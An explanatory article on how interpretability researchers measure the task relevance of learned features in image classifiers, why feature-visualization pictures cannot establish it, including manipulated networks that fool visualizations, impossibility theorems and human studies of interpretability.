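# Measuring how much a learned feature matters to a task, and why pictures of features cannot show it

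## What a picture of a feature shows and what relevance to a task means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a large set of numbers it acquires by training on examples. A network that learns to classify photographs also learns to represent properties of photographs that no programmer listed for it, such as edges, fur, wheels and dogs' ears. These are called learned features. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies them, have to establish what a given feature is and how much the network depends on it for a particular task. That dependence is the feature's relevance, though many papers call it importance.

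The best-known way to study features in image classifiers is to make pictures of them. These pictures are often vivid and easy to recognise, but they give no evidence that the features matter to the task.

### Units, activations and directions

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, and the last layer gives a score for every class. In a convolutional network, the usual design in early work on image classifiers, a layer runs the same set of detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as a cube. Two axes give the position, and the third gives the detector, or channel. Each cell holds an activation, which is one neuron's value for that image. A unit is either a neuron or a whole channel. GoogLeNet (or Inception V1), the classifier used for many of the famous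 pictures of features, has more than 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features*.

Many units respond to more than one feature. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and because of them they also look for features in combinations of neurons. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in this space gives each neuron a weight, and the direction's activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that random directions often look meaningful too, although less often than single neurons do. They wrote that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

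Nine years later, the idea that features are directions is still a hypothesis. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

### From noise to a picture

Feature visualization is a search for an image that makes a chosen unit or direction activate strongly. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search begins with random noise. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up. It then moves all the pixels a little way along the gradient:

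x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

In this formula, x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation on it, and η is the step size. For a channel, a(x) is the sum of the activations at all positions. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives almost the same formula. The procedure, called gradient ascent, finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest.

On its own, this fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got images full of fine-grained noise that activated the units strongly but looked like nothing recognizable. The noise seemed closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. The remedy is regularization, meaning any constraint that keeps the image closer to natural ones. One approach penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step, which suppresses the noise but also some real edges. Another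 shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. The strongest constraint uses a second model that has learned what real photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the second model.

Their recipe ran for 2,560 steps. At each step it padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8. None of these numbers comes from the network, but they affect the finished picture, so a different recipe can give a different picture of the same unit.

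The alternative is to search a collection of real images for the ones that activate the unit strongly. These dataset examples need no regularization, and a search can also find images that activate the unit weakly or moderately. But the images may also contain things that merely tend to appear alongside whatever activates the unit. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball. Those images can't show whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both together. Optimization can separate the cause of the activation from what usually accompanies it, but it normally produces only a single extreme example.

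Optimized images and dataset examples work best together. An optimized image for one GoogLeNet unit suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that penalized similarity among them. Some of the new images had no eyes, so fur texture became the better description. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

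### Response, presence and dependence

Suppose all this evidence indicates that a channel detects floppy ears, and someone gives the network a photograph of a Labrador. We can then ask what the feature responds to, how strongly it is present in this photograph, and how much the output depends on it.

Response is how the channel activates across all possible images, and the picture and the dataset examples are evidence about it. Presence is the channel's activation on a single image, which can be measured by running the network. Dependence is how the later layers use that activation. For example, a class score might equal 0.1 times the activation of feature A plus 3 times the activation of feature B. If an image gives A an activation of 10 and B an activation of 1, A's activation is ten times larger, but A contributes 1 to the score while B contributes 3. If A's multiplier were changed to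 zero, A would contribute nothing, but its picture would stay the same because the search that produced it uses only the layers up to the unit.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues distinguish what would change a network's behaviour from what caused its current behaviour. A feature with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the current score, but switching it on might change that score a great deal.

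Sharkey and colleagues (2025) make much the same basic distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that a description of a component can cover what makes it activate, what happens once it has activated, or, preferably, both. They list dataset examples and feature visualization as methods for studying causes, ablation and steering as methods for studying effects, and attribution as a method for studying both.

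The researchers who made these pictures famous recognized early that pictures alone were not enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ended their 2017 article with a list of unfinished work that included "finding which units are most meaningful", and they wrote that feature visualization by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Four months later, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a Google blog post announcing the article of the same name. They wrote that the previous year's work "was missing something important" because it didn't show how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The new article added attribution scores to the pictures, so that a user could see both that the network had detected a floppy ear and that this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". In that design, all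 the information about relevance is in the scores, and the pictures label the channels the scores belong to. Later researchers proved limits on what such pictures can establish.

### Tools that address dependence

An attribution score is the part of a model's output credited to an element of the input or to an internal feature. When the elements are pixels, the scores form a heatmap over the image called a saliency map. Many saliency maps are computed from the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. They show which regions of a single image influenced the output, but not which internal features those regions activated.

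Ablation is an intervention in which the experimenter fixes a feature's activation at zero, or at its average over many inputs, runs the network again and records what changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a layer's activations, replacing h with h + αv, where h is the activations, v is the direction and α is a strength the experimenter picks. If the output changes as predicted, the direction can influence the output, but this does not show whether the network ordinarily relies on that direction.

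Some methods start from a human concept instead of a unit. A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates a layer's activations on examples of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on other examples. Both can succeed using information that is present in the activations but that the network never uses.

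Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their neurons are often polysemantic. Much recent work on them therefore relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, each z is the activation of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant offset. The set often holds many more directions than the layer has neurons, and on any one token most of the z values are zero. Researchers often call such a direction, together with its activation, a latent, since "feature" already has several meanings. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sets out the standard training objective, which adds the error in rebuilding h to a penalty on the size of the z values. This objective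 includes no task and rewards a latent only for helping to rebuild the activations, which alone does not make the latent relevant to anything the model is asked to do.

### What a relevance score has to specify

Barez and colleagues define the effect of intervening on a component S, for one input x, as a difference between two runs of the network:

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x; S ← r))

Here f is the network, M is a measure of the outcome, and r is a reference activation that replaces the component's own. Averaging s over a set of inputs gives a score for S on the behaviour those inputs represent. A number labelled "relevance" is therefore incomplete unless its author states the task, the population of inputs, the outcome measure and the comparison state. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found a similar structure in methods that score input features. It describes 26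 of these methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes the feature's influence.

A feature's relevance depends on the decision being made. Floppy ears count in favour of both "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". If they raise both scores by the same amount, a floppy-ear detector helps to tell a Labrador from a tabby cat but not from a beagle. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics network, tests causal relevance "always relative to a specific downstream head", a head being the output stage for one kind of prediction. Removing a feature tests whether the head depends on it, and writing the feature in tests whether it can steer the head.

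A feature's relevance can be measured over one photograph, all photographs of Labradors, or an entire dataset. A feature that activates on one image in a thousand can determine the answer for that image and still have an average effect near zero across the dataset. In language models, the population can be as small as a single token. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated latents from sparse autoencoders for two small Google models and found that the choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the measured effect, more than the identity of the latent and the choice of autoencoder combined. Researchers usually measure at the token where the latent is most active, and the five published papers that Noël audited mostly do not report the position.

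Outcome measures can also disagree. A class's probability rises when its own score rises or when the scores of competing classes fall, so a feature may affect the probability without changing the class's own score. Scaling the effect can also reverse a conclusion. Noël, for example, compared rarely active latents with latents from a randomized control. By the raw change in the model's output, the real latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the controls. When the change was divided by the size of the intervention, the ratio for the same latents and data was about 1.69.

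The comparison state is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose a unit's activation on a photograph is 5, its average over the dataset is 4.8, and each unit of activation adds 2 to the class score. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the score by 10, while replacing it with the average lowers the score by 0.4. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the effect of losing the unit's signal altogether, and the second measures the effect of losing only what was unusual in this photograph. Covert and colleagues list other options, including drawing replacement values from other inputs and training separate models without the feature.

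Whatever replaces the ablated channel, the rest of the network stays in place and may compensate. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied three image classifiers, separating how much information a channel carries about the task from whether other channels in its layer could take its place. Removing a highly informative channel may do little harm when its neighbours carry overlapping information. Within layers, a channel's task information had almost no rank correlation (0.012 on average) with the amount of input variation it captures, which is one part of their account of replaceability. Their "task relevance" is a statistical association with the task, so it differs from the dependence that ablation measures. An ablation score near zero may mean that the network doesn't use the channel, or that it does but other channels can compensate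 for its removal.

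## Why a picture does not determine relevance

A unit's layer divides the network into two parts. The first part, h, turns an image x into that layer's activations, h(x), which include the unit's activation, a(x). The second part, g, turns those activations into the output, so the whole network computes g(h(x)).

Feature visualization uses only the early part. Its result is, roughly, the image that maximizes

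a(x) − λR(x)

where R is the regularizer's penalty on unnatural-looking images and λ is the weight of that penalty. There is no g in this formula. The relevance score that Barez and colleagues define does need g. In this notation it is

M(g(h)) − M(g(h; a ← r))

If g changes but the early part stays the same, the search produces the same picture, pixel for pixel, from the same random start. The relevance score, however, may be zero or large, positive or negative.

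Suppose the picture of unit 1 shows a crisp floppy ear and the picture of unit 2 shows a murky texture. The network's score for "Labrador" is 0 × a₁ + 3 × a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the units' activations. If a photograph gives a₁ = 5 and a₂ = 2, the score is 6. Setting a₁ to zero leaves the score at 6, while setting a₂ to zero reduces it to 0. If we swap the two weights, the score becomes 15 and all of it comes from unit 1. The swap changes neither picture, so the pictures cannot show which of the two networks they came from.

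Pictures and relevance may still be related in trained networks. Training adjusts the early layers through the later ones, so the task would not train a unit that never affected the output to detect ears or anything else. Units with recognizable pictures may well matter more than average. But *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often give meaningful-looking pictures too. Finding out how strong the connection is requires measurements that involve g.

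The pictures also have no common scale. Multiplying a unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. The image that most activates the unit also stays the same, so the picture alone can't show whether the activation peaks at 0.5 or at 500. Olah and Satyanarayan noted that grids of such pictures omit the size of the activations, and they scaled each cell to show it. The scaled cells show how strongly the feature is present in one photograph, but they don't show the weights in g.

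The picture also depends on the researcher's choice of the penalty R. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the image maximizing a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about what images look like, and the picture reflects both the feature and that assumption.

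Chance also affects which picture a search produces. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model of how brain regions respond to video. Repeated searches for a face-selective region all produced face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like.

### Networks built to give false pictures

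A picture need not even reflect what a unit responds to in photographs, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (ICML 2024). They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data, and they built networks in which this happens.

Their fooling circuit consists of six units inside GoogLeNet. Two of them are ordinary class units, one for feathers and one for donuts. Another is a small added classifier, e, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a feature visualization search. The remaining three compute

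B = max(0, donut − k·e)

C = max(0, feather + k·e − k)

A = B + C

where "donut" and "feather" are the activations of those two units and k is a constant at least as large as either can get. Suppose k is 100, donut is 4 and feather is 7. On a photograph, e is 1, so B is 0, C is 7 and A is 7, which means that A copies the feather unit. During a search, e is 0, so B is 4, C is 0 and A copies the donut unit. The gradient then flows only through the donut side. The search draws a donut for a unit that detects feathers in every photograph.

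The classifier's task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces an image that resembles a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained the classifier on the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, the standard collection for image classifiers, and on 472,500 images from various stages of the search. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Turning off the random shifts and rotations in the search changed the pictures substantially but didn't make the classifier more likely to mistake them for photographs.

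Using a copy of the circuit for every class, Geirhos and colleagues could shuffle the pictures of the whole last layer. They could also replace the donut unit with a filter containing an image of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa, which the search then produced. With every picture in the last layer false, the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (how often its highest-scoring class is correct) fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. Its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest-scoring) fell from 88.858% to 88.330%. Even on photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the altered network gave the same prediction as the original 98.62% of the time.

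Silent units achieve something similar without a classifier. They exploit the fact that a search usually drives a unit's activation far above anything a photograph produces. In one layer of ResNet-50, another common image classifier, Geirhos and colleagues replaced each activation y with

y + max(0, c(x) − t)

where c(x) is the response of a new filter, made by combining the unit's own filter with an unrelated one, and t is a threshold too high for photographs to reach. On photographs the added term is zero. During a search it switches on and takes over the gradient. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change at all. In a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples, the gap between photographs and search images was smaller. The trick still worked there, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

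These constructions matter because researchers normally measure relevance on real images, while the search for a picture passes through inputs unlike any real image. A network's behaviour on those inputs can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. Building such a construction requires access to the model and a motive, such as a company's wish to get past an outside auditor. The constructions also leave traces, because the added parts are visible in the architecture and, in the fooling circuit, the original donut and feather units keep their true pictures.

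In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues did away with the added parts by retraining the existing weights. They trained the network so that a search from the usual random starts moves toward an image of their choice, while a second training term kept activations on real images close to their old values. In ResNet-50, the picture for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell by one percentage point, from 76.13% to 75.13%. They propose checking the real images that activate the unit most, which stayed mostly consistent with its true class. This check can also fail, because other researchers have manipulated dataset examples as well.

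### Pictures and photographs in an ordinary network

Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used the class units in the last layer because we know what those units are supposed to detect. If the picture for "cat" shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, running that picture through the network should produce activations similar to those from cat photographs, at least in the layers that respond to object parts and whole objects.

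They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations in a layer and ignores their exact sizes. They then rescaled it against two baselines:

(picture vs. same class − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

Here "same class" is the average similarity between two photographs of one class, "different classes" is the average between photographs of two different classes, and "picture vs. same class" compares a picture with photographs of its own class. A result of 1 means the network processes the picture as it would another photograph of the class. If the class is "cat", a result of 0 means the picture is no more similar to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza is.

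The result was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computation, so the test used ten randomly chosen classes with ten pictures each, and only a sample of the possible pairs.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the pictures fail simply because they are unusual images. They repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contained only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in its last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same class in these collections much more similarly than it processed the pictures and the ImageNet photographs. A modest shift away from the training images therefore doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger shift could, but a picture that far from real images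 would still be a poor guide to how the network processes them.

Their conclusion is that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That is broader than a test of ten classes in one network can support, and they list the choice of networks among their limitations. The test also appears to compare a layer's activations position by position, so a picture covered in repeated cat faces would score lower for its layout as well as its content. Passing the test would also be weak evidence that a picture shows the right feature. Suppose a unit detects grass, and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, even though it suggests that the unit detects cows.

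### What the highest point of a function reveals

A better search may not solve these problems. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method based on maximizing activation can have a general guarantee, even if the search works perfectly.

Treat the unit's activation a(x) as a function from images to numbers between 0 and 1. Assume that the search finds the image x_max where the activation is highest and the image x_min where it is lowest, along with the two activations:

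Φ(a) = (x_min, x_max, a_min, a_max)

This is more information than an ordinary feature visualization provides. Someone who has understood the unit should be able to use it to predict the unit's activation on other images. A decoder, D, is any rule that takes the four items and gives a predicted activation D(x) for every image x.

Proposition 1 says that some decoder always achieves

|a(x) − D(x)| ≤ (a_max − a_min)/2 for every image x.

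A predictor that always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never off by more than half the range, and it does not use the pictures.

Theorem 1 says that the pictures don't improve on this. Take any decoder and any function a from one of several broad classes, such as the functions that neural networks can compute. The same class then contains a function a′ for which Φ(a′) = Φ(a) and

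|a′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (a_max − a_min)/2 for some image x.

The proof reduces the image to a single number x between 0 and 1 and uses two functions, a₁ and a₂, which both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. a₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. a₂ rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. The four items in Φ fit both functions, so the decoder has to make the same prediction for both. But at x = 0.5 one activation is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are piecewise linear and never decrease, and a large enough neural network can compute either one, so knowing that a unit has these properties would not let the decoder avoid this error.

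Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the decoder only has to judge whether an activation is above or below the midpoint m = (a_max + a_min)/2. For any decoder and any non-constant function a in these classes, there is again a function a′ with the same Φ and an image x for which the judgement is wrong. The same pair of functions proves this, since at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum.

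Geirhos and colleagues worked through a range of assumptions about the unit, and asked in each case what someone could reliably predict from the pictures:

| What is known about the unit's function | Exact activation? | Activation within a chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize average error | No | No | No |
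| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of the negative answers are weaker than others. For convex functions, the proof guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range, not half. For linear functions with several inputs, the pictures fail only when the extremes lie at certain corners of the input space. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make such functions recoverable.

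The theorems about a unit's response also limit what pictures can show about its relevance. Suppose we know the later part of the network exactly, and it multiplies the unit's activation by 3. If the activation lies between 0 and 1, the unit contributes between 0 and 3 to the score. The pictures provide no general guarantee that narrows this range for a particular photograph. Researchers have proved related limits for attribution scores.

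### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

These worst-case results show that every picture has a possible misleading counterpart, but not that the units in real networks are often misleading. A decoder that is right about a and wrong about a′ will still do well in practice if training hardly ever produces functions like a′.

The error in the theorems is also the error on the worst image in the entire input space, and nearly all of that space is noise that no camera would produce. A picture could be a good guide to a unit's activation on photographs and still count as a failure under the theorems because it fails on some meaningless pattern.

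Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are the kind of simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn. They concede that nobody knows how often it does, because finding out would require a detailed understanding of which functions training on realistic data tends to produce, and that is a large unsolved problem. In experiments, people do use such pictures to predict activations better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems because those people may be looking at units that happen to suit their way of reading pictures, but they cannot know this in advance.

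There is a little evidence about which units those might be. If simple functions are easier to understand from their extremes, then units with straighter search paths should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for 84 GoogLeNet units, using existing data on how well people could interpret them. The angle between the first steps of the search had a rank correlation of −0.36 with interpretability, so people tended to understand units with straighter starts better. But the distance of the whole path from a straight line showed no relationship with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

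### Exploration, and pictures closer to real images

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend these pictures for exploration, though not for confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples. They also ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the layer-by-layer test on it. Their advice is sensible for studying relevance, because a picture can suggest which feature to test and an ablation can then test it.

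Another response is to make better pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real images, instead of one that maximizes activation. For a class unit, the reference images are about 50 random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of real images that activate the unit most. For each channel in several layers, the method separately sorts the activations for the generated image and for the reference images, then penalizes the squared difference between values of the same rank. If an eye detector is active in only a few places in real photographs of dogs, an image covered in eyes gets a large penalty.

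For units inside the network, VITAL also weights the activations by relevance scores from an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It does this to keep unrelated features out of the picture, such as grass in the picture of an ear detector. The scores estimate how much earlier channels contribute to the pictured unit, not how much that unit contributes to the task, so they describe the early part of the split network.

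Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods. Fourier is the standard approach from 2017, MACO refines it by holding some image statistics at typical values, and DeepInversion matches feature statistics but works only for classes. For each picture of a class, they checked whether ResNet-50 itself assigned it to that class, and whether CLIP, a separate model trained to connect images with text, did too. They also computed the FID, which measures how far the pictures' internal features are from those of real images (lower is better).

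| Pictures of ResNet-50 classes | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% | 422.44 |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 360.74 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 35.76 |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 58.79 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% | – |

CLIP recognized the VITAL pictures almost as often as real photographs. Across 90 units inside the network, a VITAL picture activated its unit more strongly than one of the 50 real images that activate it most about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO. In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than the alternatives, and their own descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the true class. In another study, 42 participants used pictures of inner units to predict how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. They were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL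 and 88.89% with MACO.

The class results need some caution, though. VITAL gets photographs of the class as references, so we should expect its pictures to look like the class. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter by adding images from other classes. With 20 of these, CLIP's accuracy dropped from 66.62% to 47.30%, while ResNet-50 still put 99.93% of the pictures in the intended class. The pictures had become visibly worse, but the network's own accuracy did not reflect this. The layer-by-layer test would have a similar problem, because VITAL directly optimizes something close to what that test measures.

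Zhou and colleagues count VITAL among the methods whose pictures still mix the feature with the preferences of the regularizer. They also object to showing a single optimum, since the most extreme image can be very unlike the typical images that activate a feature. They instead draw several images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·a(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, approximated by an image generator, and β controls how strongly the feature's activation counts. They tried this on 100 sparse autoencoder features from the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, without knowing which method had produced it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, though the experiment did not include VITAL. Zhou and colleagues warn that their reliance on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to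 the model.

They also argue that a picture of a feature should be made without reference to the task. Some methods look for images that both activate a feature and score highly for a class or text description, so the result may reflect the task more than the feature. To demonstrate this, they held a feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while raising the images' match to a fixed text description from 4 to 41, and the images changed into pictures of something else.

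## Experiments on what people learn from feature pictures

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether people correctly interpret pictures of the units that training produces, which takes experiments on people to find out. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes how researchers applied psychophysics, which measures how stimuli such as images relate to what observers perceive, to neural networks. They tested whether a person who had seen a unit's picture could predict how the unit would respond to a new image. This question has a right answer, unlike the question of whether a picture looks informative.

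Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

where P is a probability. The subtraction matters because people can often guess well from the test images alone.

### Choosing between two photographs

Earlier studies had tested people on explanations of a network's final decisions, including a test of saliency maps in the paper that introduced concept activation vectors. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside the network. Participants saw two sets of nine images on opposite sides of the screen, one set that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and one that activates it as little as possible. Between the sets were two photographs, one from each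 extreme of the channel's activations, and participants had to click on the one that activates the channel strongly. Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

Ten participants chose correctly 82±4% of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations (the margin is two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to chance. The visualizations therefore raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. With dataset examples, ordinary photographs that Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, participants chose correctly 92±2% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with the visualizations.

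In a second experiment, 23 participants answered correctly 72±4% of the time with feature visualizations and 91±3% of the time with dataset examples. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. In the first experiment, the difference between units that look especially interpretable and units picked at random was small and not statistically significant. Published pictures may be hand-picked, but the choice of units doesn't seem to affect these results much.

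The test images were photographs, which might seem to give dataset examples an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural images. A bigger reservation is that they made the task as easy as they could by taking the test photographs from the extremes of activation. They describe their results as an upper bound and say they were often surprised when participants found the correct image.

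### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Feature visualization is supposed to separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Someone who has learned this from the pictures should be able to predict how the unit's activation changes when part of an image is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people this prediction as a task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

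In the paper's example trial, the reference pictures contain bird-like shapes. Beside them is a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water, and below it are two copies, one with a square covering the bird and one with a square covering the dog. The participant must pick the copy that activates the unit more strongly. If the unit detects birds, the answer is the copy with the dog covered, because the bird is still visible.

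The real trials were harder. A program placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. The square was 40% as wide as the image and had the average colour of the pixels it covered. The experiment used 18 GoogLeNet units and five groups of 50 crowd workers. One group saw feature visualizations, one saw dataset examples, one saw a mixture of both, and one saw dataset examples blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

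Accuracy was 68±4% with feature visualizations and 60±3% with no pictures. The alternatives gave 66% to 67%, which is not significantly different from feature visualizations. The benefit of the pictures had shrunk to about 8 percentage points, and the results did not support the claim that feature visualizations reveal causes better than photographs do.

Some simple rules that use no knowledge of the unit came close. Choosing the copy whose square covers less of the main object was correct about 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less pixel variation.

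To check whether the crowd workers had been careless or had misunderstood the task, the two lead authors did all the trials themselves, in every condition. They scored only 1% to 6% better, so inattention is an unlikely explanation for the workers' scores. However, two people who saw the same images several times give only a rough estimate of the best possible performance. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so some trials may have had little to detect.

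Percentages from different versions of this task are not comparable. The human study in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced MACO, used the same procedure except for the placement of one of the squares. For the same reason, the 95% accuracy that Görgün and colleagues reported for VITAL can't be compared with the 68% here.

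### Larger models, and a score without people

Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand, since they have more room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the task in which people choose between two photographs. The nine models they compared ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

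Scale made no practical difference to people's scores. With dataset examples, people scored around 80% on every model, and they did no better on newer models than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Dataset examples helped people more than feature visualizations did for every model where the experiment compared the two.

The results were more worrying when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test photographs, for two of the models, with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These still activate the unit more than almost any other image in the dataset. Accuracy with dataset examples dropped sharply, and accuracy with feature visualizations fell nearly to chance. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so there was no obvious sign that the unit behaved differently on the new photographs. People had learned to recognize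 the extremes but knew much less about the rest of the range, as one would expect from the theorems about maximum and minimum activations.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. The order of the two models in the 2023 study reverses when their scores are measured against these baselines. The control results don't support the idea that scale helps, but they do mean that small differences between models in that study are unreliable. The same problem may also affect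 the 2020 experiment, where three participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

Human tests are expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly activating test photograph q₊ and the weakly activating one q₋, and let E₊ and E₋ be the two sets of reference images. If s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the probability of a correct choice is

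p = σ(α · [(s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)) − (s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋))])

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how confident the choice is. The probability p is high when q₊ looks more like the strongly activating images than q₋ does. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Human accuracy is a noisy estimate from about 30 people per unit, so even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted. Since DreamSim compares only the images, the original task may in large part measure how alike a unit's top images look.

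The score made it possible to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet ranked first for average interpretability. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. During training, a ResNet-50's average score rose steeply in the first pass through the data, then declined while the network kept getting better at classification. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that simple detectors, such as ones for colour, come first and that more complex ones then replace them.

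### People and models as raters

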